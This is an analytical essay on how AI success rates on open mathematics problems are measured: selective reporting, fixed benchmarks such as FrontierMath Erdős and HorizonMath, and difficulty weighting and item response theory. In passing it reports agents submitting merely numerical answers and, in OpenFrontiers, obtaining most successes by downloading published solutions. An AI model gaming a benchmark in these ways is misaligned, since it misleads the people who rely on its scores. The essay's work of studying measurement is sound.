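The total of 4,000 is an improvement on August, when outsiders had only a rumor, but it does not fully answer the group's question about problems of comparable difficulty. A rate of 9.3% could mean that the model had roughly the same chance of solving each problem, or that it solved 37% of 1,000 approachable problems and none of the other 3,000. A mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a particular problem would want to know which was true.

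The shortage of prompts matters because a prompt can contain a hint, or push the model toward a disproof when most mathematicians expect a proof. In September, OpenAI had assigned some agents to prove statements and others to disprove them. Prompts are available for only ten of the 372 results, and those ten may not be typical, so readers cannot check how much help of this kind the model usually got. OpenAI presented the extra details as a matter of "scientific transparency and openness" but did not explain in the announcement why it had stopped at ten.

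Google DeepMind had already come closer to this standard in its papers on the Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus sweeps. Those sweeps covered far fewer problems than OpenAI's release, and most of the solved problems were less important. Still, the papers show that a company can publish its failures in detail without revealing how its model works.

AGMAI also urged companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing. It would have preferred that they stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and it made its other recommendations because they were doing so anyway. While OpenAI's model remains private, outsiders cannot rerun it on the roughly 3,600 problems for which the company published no result, so they cannot find out whether a second attempt would have succeeded. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly.

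## What success rates appear when the problems are fixed in advance?

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's unreleased model, but they can test any model they have access to on a fixed problem set. This is a list of problems chosen before testing, with the outcome reported for every one. Testers therefore cannot leave out the problems a model fails to solve, and readers know how many it was given. Several benchmarks of research mathematics now work roughly this way. Their best success rates range from 3% to 90%, mostly because the lists are so different.

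### How Bloom chose the 68 conjectures

The 3% comes from FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, released with Bloom in September 2026. Bloom's site had 652 unsolved problems at the time. He picked about a tenth of them, looking for the most difficult and interesting. A solution to each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. The list includes many problems for which Erdős offered no prize and leaves out some with large prizes.

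This choice was meant to keep neglected problems out of the score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concedes that the selection is highly subjective but argues that even a coarse sorting is better than treating all Erdős problems alike. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, mathematicians had worked on most of the chosen problems for decades.

The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. One problem contributes two parts, and another, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, contributes three conjectures. It asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each. A proof of one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three to a model's total. Bloom otherwise avoided problems whose solutions would directly settle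 one another. Seven of the chosen problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and he thinks one new insight might answer all seven, though that would be surprising.

### The Lean check and the $300 limit

A model resolves a conjecture by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI was still looking for more expert reviews when it announced the benchmark. A program called Comparator checks each submission in isolation and accepts only proofs of the exact listed statement that make no extra assumptions.

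Each model gets one attempt per conjecture. The attempt ends when Comparator accepts a proof, the model has spent $300, or it has worked for 72 hours. The model has no human help or internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with discovery. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model that found such an argument in FrontierMath Erdős would almost certainly run out of money before it could write it in Lean, and it would score the same as a model that had made no progress.

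### Two resolutions and a price correction

Adamczewski and Bloom tested Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

One of the two was Problem 74, about coloring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colors. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colors even if every finite part was extremely close to needing only two. Astra disproved this in 15 hours for $218 by showing that three colors are always enough when the finite parts are sufficiently close to needing only two. The other was Problem 126, about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. Astra proved it in 16 hours for $247. With a $200 limit, all five models would probably have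 scored zero.

Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that result does not count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt at the real prices and counted only resolutions that cost at most $300. This removed Problem 1, which had cost $405, and lowered the score from three conjectures to two. Problem 1 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, so a company choosing what to announce would surely have led with it.

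The failures needed no such correction, because an attempt that failed with more than $500 would normally also have failed with $300. But Astra planned its work around the wrong figure. When it had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had shown that the money was nearly gone, Astra might have worked faster to finish a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this but preferred the correction to discarding the whole run.

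### How uncertain is 2 out of 68?

Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%. For a model with no successes, it would run from zero to about 5%. The true rates of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on such problems could therefore be the same.

A paired test, which compares two models on the same conjectures, leads to a similar conclusion. It counts only the conjectures that exactly one model resolved, and there are two of those. If the models were equally good, each of the two would be equally likely to have been resolved by either model, so the same model would resolve both half the time (p = 0.5). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05. To reach that level, Astra would have needed six such resolutions, with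 none by the other model.

The comparison may also be unfair to the older models. By August 2026, people had been giving Erdős problems to public models for months. If GPT-5.5 could easily solve one, there was a good chance that somebody had already found out, and the problem was no longer open for Bloom to choose. So the list was probably missing some problems that older models could solve, whereas fewer people had been able to try Astra. A zero for GPT-5.5 on this list does not mean it could never have solved a problem of this quality.

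### The additional attempts

Epoch AI also gave the same version of Astra further attempts at the conjectures, with larger budgets and changes to the agent software. These attempts do not count towards the benchmark score, but the table combines them with the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
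| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | None | 0 of 172 | |

The remaining seven conjectures had fewer than two completed attempts each, partly because technical failures cut some attempts short.

The successes are spread very unevenly. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7%. If it had a 7% chance on every conjecture, the probability of succeeding in all six attempts at Problem 74 would be about one in seven million. Astra can apparently resolve Problems 74 and 126 every time it tries, has a moderate chance on three more, and has little or no chance on most of the rest. The 7% is also not a useful success rate because it counts Problem 74 six times and the typical failed conjecture about three times.

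A second benchmark run would therefore probably have given two out of 68 again, because every success on Problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300 and every success on the other three conjectures cost more. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three. The interval of 0.4% to 10% is wide mainly because the list had so few problems of this kind, rather than because Astra's results vary much between runs.

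The repeats also strengthen the case that Astra was better than at least some of the older models on those two problems. The other four models made one attempt at each problem, and all eight attempts failed. If each model had at least a 50% chance of solving each problem, all eight attempts would fail less than 0.5% of the time. But each model made only two attempts, so the evidence against any particular one is weak. A model with a 50% chance on each problem would fail on both a quarter of the time.

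Luck mattered much more for Problems 548 and 571. If a conjecture has a one-in-three chance of being solved on each attempt, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. The 56 conjectures without a success could easily include one or two with those odds.

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, but the 14 successful ones cost only about $4,600, or 2% of that. Epoch AI puts the cost of the original run at roughly $20,000, although at Astra's real prices the failed attempts alone must have cost about $36,000. The original run had already resolved Problems 74, 126 and 1. The remaining $180,000 to $200,000 or so added only two new conjectures to the total.

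Some conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to resolve were solved. By October 29, somebody had solved 17 of the conjectures on the list, including 12 that were not among Astra's five. At most seven of those 12 had few completed attempts, so at least five must come from the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to resolve. The 17 are 25% of the list, but that figure combines the efforts of everyone who tried, so it can't be compared with the 3% for one attempt by one model.

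Published solutions could end up in a model's training data. This had not yet affected the scores in October, because every model tested by then had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

### The same models on easier conjectures

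Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, but they scored 44% and 43% on OEIS Open. OEIS Open, also by Adamczewski, uses the 492 conjectures about integer sequences from the AlphaProof Nexus experiments. Its scores come from a random subset of 100, with one attempt and up to $200 per conjecture.

The conditions were otherwise similar. Both benchmarks require a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation, and neither gives models internet access. FrontierMath Erdős adds the offline papers and a more elaborate agent, but *OEIS Open* found that neither addition improved the results. Almost all of the gap must therefore come from the problems.

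The sequence conjectures had mostly received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of the conjectures, so the scores partly measure how well models handle the kind of question he asks. The benchmark removes reporting bias and target selection by the tester, since every model tries every conjecture, but the problems are still mostly neglected ones.

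Because the subset of 100 is random, its results can be used to estimate results on the full list, where 44% would be about 216 resolutions. But the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, far more than the difference between 43% and 44%.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the full list, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Across the benchmark, a tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of leveling off at $200. Comparing one model's score at $50 with a later model's score at $200 could therefore overstate the improvement between them.

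Some of the resolutions may settle a misstated version of the problem, because Adamczewski used Gemini's Lean translations without rechecking them. A faulty statement tends to be easier to settle than the real conjecture, so errors probably raise the scores, though they have no obvious reason to favor one model over another. The choice of checking program matters less. With Comparator, which future versions will use, Claude Opus 4.8 would have had 144 resolutions instead of 147.

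### Problems that may have no solution

Lean benchmarks accept a disproof, so a solver can succeed even when the conjecture is false. Two other benchmarks don't use Lean and instead ask for an object or formula that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. If none exists, no solver can succeed.

The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has the strictest rule for excluding neglected problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board reviews them. Even a problem in the lowest of four tiers, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Counts of Erdős problems lack this kind of rating by earlier human effort.

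Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom put the list at 50 problems, so by this guess a perfect system could solve between 30 and 45 of them. Two problems were removed from the list in July 2026 because their checking programs could not reliably recognize a correct answer.

This benchmark does not produce a success rate, and Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores for individual models. Models try each problem four times. When a model solves one, Epoch AI removes that problem from the official list and adds it to a count of solved problems. It also removes problems that humans solve. Later models therefore face a different list from earlier ones.

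Reporting bias could also return, because Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs. A buyer can make unlimited private attempts and announce only the one that worked. As of July, OpenAI was the only buyer.

The second benchmark, HorizonMath, gives percentages, but its headline figure includes problems that humans had already solved. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 113 problems, ten of which have known answers and are used for calibration. With one attempt per problem, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of the 113, or 11.5%. Seven of those 13 were calibration problems, so it solved six of the 103 previously unsolved problems, or 5.8%.

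Two of the six results improve a published bound, so they are not resolutions in the strict sense. The other four are exact formulas for numbers that mathematicians could previously only approximate. The benchmark accepts a formula if it agrees with the known value to as many as 20 digits. Wang and colleagues call a matching formula a strong conjecture until somebody proves it, though experts verified all six results. The team had rated three of the six problems in advance as likely to be solvable with known techniques, and the other three as one level harder.

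The rules forbid answers that merely compute the number to high precision, and a language model screens for them. It rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, that had passed the numerical check. Accepting them would have raised Sol's success rate by 44 percentage points.

The list is only partly fixed, since outsiders can propose additions and Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier version with 101 problems. AI agents searched the literature for candidate problems, and human experts narrowed them down. Some of the problems may be impossible, such as finding three 10-by-10 Latin squares (grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column) that fit together in a particular way. Nobody knows whether such squares exist. A score of 5.8% could therefore mean a higher success rate on the problems that have a solution.

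### Problems that somebody had already solved

First Proof contains only questions that its contributors have already answered, so none of the problems is impossible. This means they are not open problems in the full sense, although no solution is in print for a model to copy. Models can write their proofs in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean.

The first round, in February 2026, let companies run their own models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers ran all the tests themselves. Four AI systems had 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. About thirty specialists graded the 39 answers (one was missing because of a technical fault) without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

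Seven out of ten is the combined result of four systems, so it is closer to a pass@4 than to one system's success rate. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some answers were borderline. Referees can disagree about whether a gap in a proof is minor, an uncertainty that does not arise in Lean.

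The organizers asked for questions with a human proof of at most eight pages, so the problems were not a random sample of research questions. They also had the contributors first try their problems on several public models, and discarded two problems because the models found results in the literature that quickly gave the answer. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining problems. As with FrontierMath Erdős, this makes the list harder for the models already tried than for newer ones.

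Scores were higher in the third round, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly, up from five for OpenAI's model in the second round. ProofCouncil, an academic system that uses Astra as its base, answered nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, answered none. The increase from five to seven could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.65), and the problems were different and could have proofs of up to 12 pages. Better models may well explain the increase, but these scores alone cannot show that.

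Extra computing also helped. ProofCouncil answered two more of the ten problems correctly than Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 instead of $36, about fifty times as much. In the second round, some systems had cost nearly $1,000 on a single problem and still got it wrong.

Astra's success rate on research mathematics is 70% here and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The rates differ so much because finding a short proof that one mathematician has already found is much easier than settling a famous conjecture that generations have failed to settle, and because only one of the tests requires Lean.

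Another way to guarantee that a problem has a solution is to choose one that has already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 110 problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026 and 90 that were still open. It tested seven AI agents on 40 of the solved problems and ten of the open ones, with one attempt of up to three hours at each. Without access to outside sources, the best agent, GPT-6.1-sol, solved seven of the 40.

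With live web access, the same agent solved 27. Across all the agents, in 167 of the 181 successes with web access, the agent had downloaded a page with the solution, often a complete Lean proof. No agent solved an open problem without a published solution to work from. A benchmark of formerly open problems can therefore become a test of web search unless the testers block web access.

The 40 solved problems are also strongly selected, since AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of them. A problem that AI has just solved is presumably easier for AI than one that remains open, so seven out of 40 is weak evidence of the chance of solving the next open problem. To keep models from getting credit for their own developers' solutions, Yao and colleagues exclude those problems, along with any solved before the model's training cutoff. GPT-6.1-sol is left with four out of 15, which raises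 its rate from 18% to 27%, although the exclusions were meant to make the test stricter.

As with Astra's extra attempts, a few problems account for most of the successes. In the runs where no solution was available online, agents succeeded 53 times, but on only eight problems. Of the 53 successes, 44 were on three problems that humans had solved with short constructions.

The time limit was also a poor measure of effort. Without being told to continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models typically stopped within five minutes. When the testers kept telling the agents to continue until the three hours were over, GPT-6.1-sol went from two solved problems to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from none to four. Two benchmarks with the same time limit could therefore produce quite different scores for the same model.

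### What the curator's choices leave in

With a fixed list, the people who report a success no longer choose the problems, but somebody still has to. The table shows which of the main selection effects each design removes and which it keeps.

| Benchmark | Who chose the problems | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | Neglected problems, unreported failures | Loss of problems that older models could solve, need to formalize |
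| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Mathematicians and an editorial board | Neglected problems, need to formalize | Impossible problems, a list that changes as problems fall |
| HorizonMath | AI agents, then human experts | Unreported failures, need to formalize | Impossible problems, a bias towards checkable answers |
| OEIS Open | Gemini | Unreported failures, impossible problems | Neglected problems, need to formalize |
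| OpenFrontiers (solved part) | A search for recent solutions, then a scoring script | Impossible problems | Problems that AI had recently solved, need to formalize |
| First Proof | Contributors and organizers | Impossible problems, need to formalize | Short proofs only, new problems each round |

The one small exception to "impossible" in the Lean benchmarks would be a conjecture that is independent of Lean's basic axioms, since neither it nor its negation could be proved from them.

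The influence of a curator's taste is harder to remove than any of these. Bloom says that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would have made a different list, and that his has more on topics that he and Erdős both liked. He also sits on the three-person board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which leans towards number theory and combinatorics because answers in those fields are often easy to check. If AI improved only in those two fields, scores on both benchmarks could rise, which would look like independent evidence of progress across mathematics.

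## How can solved problems be weighted by difficulty?

The benchmarks mostly deal with difficulty by choosing which problems to include. A count of everything AI has solved has no such filter, so it would need difficulty weights, numbers that make harder problems count for more than easier ones. A plain count gives every problem equal weight. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an average over a list therefore depends on how many easy and hard problems it contains. Possible sources of better weights include a problem's age, its prize, the papers about it, experts' opinions, the journal that would publish a solution, and the record of earlier AI models.

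### Years open

Age is a popular measure because it makes good headlines. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes recent AI results as "Twenty-six thousand years of waiting, answered or claimed in nineteen months". When ages are added up this way, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, counts for little more than three forgotten questions from 1975. An Anthropic mathematician proved it with Claude in November 2026 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Age is also often unknown, and Yao and colleagues have the year of origin for only 27.9% of the 12,151 research problem records they collected.

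If age were a good measure of difficulty, a conjecture open for a century should be less likely to be settled next year than a new one, because mathematicians would have solved the easy ones early. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. An earlier estimate in New Scientist used only 18 problems, all solved, so it left out the conjectures that take longest.

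Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being settled each year and the average wait is 100 years. Under this model, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years and one posed yesterday both have about a 10% chance of being settled in the next decade, so an open conjecture's age would not indicate how hard it is.

But the evidence for the model is weak. Three other models fitted about as well, and 144 conjectures were too few to choose between them. The number of conjectures also grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so the number of people working on them was probably changing too. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal also found that a constant rate fitted well. Half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years,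 which implies a rate of about 0.6% a year. But Bergal's conjectures also came from Wikipedia, so the result is not really independent confirmation.

Neither study provides much evidence about obscure problems. A conjecture usually gets onto Wikipedia because it is famous, and it may be famous because it resisted many attempts. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data leave out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle.

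The Erdős problems don't seem to follow the 1% rate. If Bloom's site had listed 700 open problems throughout 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, that rate would have produced about 12 solutions. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" in that time. Some of those had older solutions that people had only just found, but the gap is still large. The attention the site brought to these problems probably mattered much more than their age.

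### Prizes, papers and expert opinion

An advantage of using Erdős's prizes as weights is that he set them before anybody knew which problems AI would solve. But the amounts reflected importance as well as difficulty, and nobody can now separate the two. Many of the problems that Adamczewski and Bloom consider most difficult have no prize, so they would get a weight of zero. Erdős could also misjudge a problem, as he apparently did with Problem 281, most of which he had already helped to prove.

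The number of earlier papers and partial results gives a rough idea of how much effort people have made to solve a problem. But mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts, so reporting bias affects the human record as well as the AI one. Large fields also produce more papers than small ones, however difficult their problems are. Citations are a worse measure. For example, the paper that posed Problem 339 has about 700 citations, most of them presumably unrelated to that problem. Partial results can also make the rest of a problem easier, especially for a language model trained on them all.

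Experts can take all of this into account, but they may be asked to rate something other than difficulty. For example, Epoch AI's tiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems measure significance. A result can be significant because other work depends on it, even if the proof turns out to be short. HorizonMath's levels are closer to difficulty because they depend on whether known techniques would probably be enough to solve the problem. Any such rating of an unsolved problem is partly a guess, since the rater hasn't seen a solution.

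Bloom used the journal test when he chose the 68 conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős. Mathematicians are practiced at this kind of judgment because they make it often as referees. But the test measures the value of a solution rather than its difficulty. A good journal might accept a short answer to an important question and reject a very difficult answer to a question that interests few people. The judgment is also much easier to make once a proof exists, but by then it partly rates the proof.

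The success rates of earlier models are the most direct measure of what is difficult for AI, but they are zero for most open problems. All seven agents in Yao and colleagues' tests failed on 32 of the 40 recently solved problems when they could not look up the solutions, although some of the 32 are surely harder than others. Some of these failures may also have occurred because agents gave up after a few minutes.

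Seven failures by AI models are also weaker evidence of difficulty than seven failures by mathematicians. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt said that the few models that are good at mathematics vary much less in their approaches than humans do, and tend to solve the same problems. A single shared weakness could therefore explain all seven failures.

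### The ProofAtlas ranking

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. A reader could easily take "top 500" to mean the 500 hardest problems rather than the 500 most important.

ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, ranks open problems by importance in its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models compare two problems at a time, based on how significant a solution would be, how central the problem is to its field, how famous it is, and whether it has scientific or practical uses. Difficulty is not one of the criteria. A statistical model then combines the comparisons into a ranking of 1,273 problems, giving full weight to judgments by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and slightly less to those by two Chinese model families, GLM and DeepSeek. ProofAtlas warns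 that the result is not an expert consensus.

The figure of 90 is uncertain. The October release included solutions of special cases, and if the 90 had the same mix as the whole release, only about 57 would be full solutions. ProofAtlas can also rank a problem and its generalization separately, so one proof could cover two entries. In the edition dated October 6, the day of the release, only six of the 500 entries are labeled "resolution claim under review" and 11 have a disputed claim. Somebody must therefore have arrived at the 90 by matching the two lists, not by using ProofAtlas's labels.

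If the figure is right, OpenAI's model surprisingly had a higher success rate on the top 500 problems than on the rest. Even if it tried all 500, it solved 18% of them, and if it tried fewer, its success rate was higher. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a success rate of at most about 8%. This assumes that the 90 entries are separate problems in OpenAI's count, but double counting would have to be very common to close the gap.

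The model apparently did at least twice as well on the problems that language models ranked as most important. OpenAI may have used more computing power on these, or skipped the ones that looked hopeless. Important problems also tend to have a larger literature to build on. Whatever the reason, weighting by this ranking would have treated the problems on which the model did best as the most difficult.

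### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, originally developed for exams, that jointly estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers. To apply it to AI, researchers start with a table that has a row for each system, a column for each problem, and cells that record which attempts succeeded.

Sun and colleagues explain why the share of systems that fail on a problem is not enough. It also matters how able those systems are. A problem that 10% of weak models solve may be easier than one that 30% of strong models solve. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, each system has one number for ability, each problem has one number for difficulty, and

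P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success is 50% if the system's ability equals the problem's difficulty, 88% if it is 2 higher, 12% if it is 2 lower, and 0.7% if it is 5 lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. Only the differences between these numbers affect the chances, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty.

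The method is most useful when systems have tried different problems. Suppose one system solves half of a list of problems with difficulty 0, and another solves half of a list of problems with difficulty 3. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the method estimates their abilities as 0 and 3. The two lists can be put on one scale only if some system has tried problems from both.

When every system tries the same list, the one-parameter model gives no extra credit for hard problems. Its best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected number of solutions equals the actual number. Two systems that each solve ten problems therefore get the same estimate, even if one solved the ten easiest and the other the ten hardest. More elaborate versions, such as the one in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), also estimate how sharply each problem separates strong systems from weak ones,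 and give more weight to those that do so more sharply.

More seriously, a problem nobody has solved has no finite difficulty estimate. Suppose a system with ability 0 makes ten independent attempts at a problem and fails every time. If the difficulty is 2, the chance of ten failures is 28%. At 5 it is 94%, and at 10 it is 99.95%. A higher difficulty always fits the failures slightly better, so the estimate goes to infinity. The data can only set a minimum difficulty, which in this example is about 1 by the usual 95% standard.

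The same thing happens to a system that has solved nothing, whose estimated ability goes to minus infinity. The method therefore can't be used for the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, because removing the 66 unsolved conjectures and the four models that scored zero leaves one model and two successes, which is not enough data to estimate anything.

Analysts can avoid infinite difficulty estimates by assuming a distribution of difficulties in advance, as Bayesian methods do. Sun and colleagues fitted their model this way. But for an unsolved problem, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the same systems have failed equally often on two problems, both get the same estimate, even if one is a Millennium Prize problem and the other is a minor question that needs one more idea.

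Item response theory also needs far more data than open problems usually provide. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models up to 32 times on each question, and their checks suggested this was enough for stable estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise difficulty estimates than a large sample of human test takers. Few open problems have had serious attempts from more than a handful of systems.

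A single difficulty scale may not be right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows some problems to suit particular models by adding a distance between each model and each problem to the formula. Such differences are probably larger between AI and humans than between models. A proof that requires checking thousands of cases could be easy for an AI agent and tedious for a mathematician, so a single number would not describe its difficulty for both.

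### How the weights can reverse a trend

Suppose AI solves 20 neglected problems in one six-month period, and 8 neglected problems and 2 hard ones in the next. If a neglected problem counts as 1 and a hard problem counts as w, the totals are 20 and 8 + 2w. The second period has the higher total when w is more than 6.

| Value of a hard problem | First period | Second period | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
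| 1 | 20 | 10 | First |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | First |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| 10 | 20 | 28 | Second |
| 50 | 20 | 108 | Second |

The same 30 solutions can therefore show progress halving or increasing fivefold. Many mathematicians would say that a really hard problem is worth more than six neglected ones, but that is a value judgment that measurement can't settle.

The candidate measures also give different results. If the neglected problems had been open for 50 years and the hard ones for 80, weighting by age would make a hard problem worth 1.6 neglected ones, and the first period would score higher. Weighting by earlier success rates could reverse that result. In the invented list of 700 problems, a single attempt had a 2% chance of solving a neglected problem and a 0.001% chance of solving a hard one. Weighting by the inverse of those chances would make one hard problem worth 2,000 neglected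 ones.

Item response theory does not resolve the disagreement, because the zero on its difficulty scale is arbitrary, and moving it does not change the model's predictions. When the difficulties serve as weights, however, the choice of zero can change which period scores higher. Those two chances correspond to difficulties about 7.6 apart. If the analyst places zero so that the neglected problems have difficulty 1, the hard ones have difficulty 8.6, and the second period scores higher. If the neglected problems have difficulty 10 instead, the hard ones have 17.6, less than twice as much, and the first period scores higher.

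Weights also do nothing to correct for the number of attempts, which could have been much higher in the second period.

### Fixing the weights beforehand

Difficulty ratings made after AI solves a problem can be biased in either direction. Critics may decide that a problem must have been easy because AI solved it. If they do this every time, no problem AI solves will count as hard, and the weighted total can't measure anything. In the example with w = 10, moving the two hard problems to the neglected group after they were solved would cut the second period's total from 28 to 10. Companies may be tempted to do the opposite and look for reasons to call a problem hard after their model has solved it.

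Judging problems to be difficult because they are still unsolved has a similar flaw. Some of the unsolved problems on Bloom's site will be difficult, but others may remain because they are awkward to state in Lean or because nobody has given them to a good model.

The remedy is to rate every problem before the models try it, publish the ratings with a date, and not change them afterward. Bloom did this with two levels, chosen and not chosen, when selecting 68 conjectures. For problems that AI has already solved, raters could use only evidence from before 2025. A problem later found to have an old solution or a faulty statement should be removed from the list entirely, because it was never an open problem of the intended kind.

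Even weights fixed in advance will tend to overstate the difficulty of the problems AI solves. Suppose experts rate 100 problems as hard, but ten of them are easier than the experts think. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each of those ten and a 1% chance of solving each of the other 90, it will solve about six problems on average, and about five of them will be ones the experts misjudged. Experts could reasonably publish a second assessment after reading the proofs, as long as they keep the original ratings next to it.

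### Separate counts for each level

Publishing a separate count for each level of difficulty avoids the need to choose a value for w. In the example, readers would see that AI solved 12 fewer neglected problems and 2 more hard ones, and could decide for themselves how to weigh the two changes. If one period has a higher count at every level, it also has a higher weighted total under any set of positive weights.

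The counts for FrontierMath: Open Problems show why this is useful. In August 2026, a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI noted that AI had solved three of the 50 problems, but mostly from "the less interesting side". A success rate of 6% would leave out that qualification. The tiers rank problems by importance, so finding out whether the three were also the easier ones would require sorting the problems separately by difficulty.

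The difficulty levels have to cover the whole range. Sun and colleagues show that if a list has no questions of medium difficulty, a model can get much better at such questions without its score changing. A tracker that recorded only neglected problems and famous conjectures could miss the same kind of progress. But with too many levels, each would contain so few solutions that the counts would depend mostly on chance.

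Even with only two difficulty levels, chance can distort the comparison. If the models and the effort had been the same in both periods, each of the two hard problems would have been equally likely to be solved in either period, and there would have been a one-in-four chance that both were solved in the second. Someone who saw only the weighted totals of 20 and 28 would not know that the whole lead depended on those two problems.

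## What can one famous solution show without a success rate?

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, was clearly a hard problem, even without difficulty weights. Levent Alpöge announced the proof, which he had found with Claude, on November 20, 2026. Someone who objects to the demand for a success rate can reply that a correct proof shows the system can produce such a proof, with whatever help it had, however many failures went unreported.

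This reply is sound, but it supports only a claim about possibility, that the system has solved such a problem at least once. Reliability is how often the system would succeed if somebody repeated the attempt or gave it similar problems, and growth is the change in that success rate between two dates. One success sets a loose minimum for reliability, but by itself it shows nothing about growth.

Suppose people try a problem once a month with the same system, and each attempt has a 10% chance of solving it. On average, the first solution comes in the tenth month. The earlier failures make the solution look like a breakthrough, although the system hasn't changed.

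### What the Riemann proof shows

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines in total. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program also found no errors. Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements match the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, so there is no real doubt that such a proof is possible with AI.

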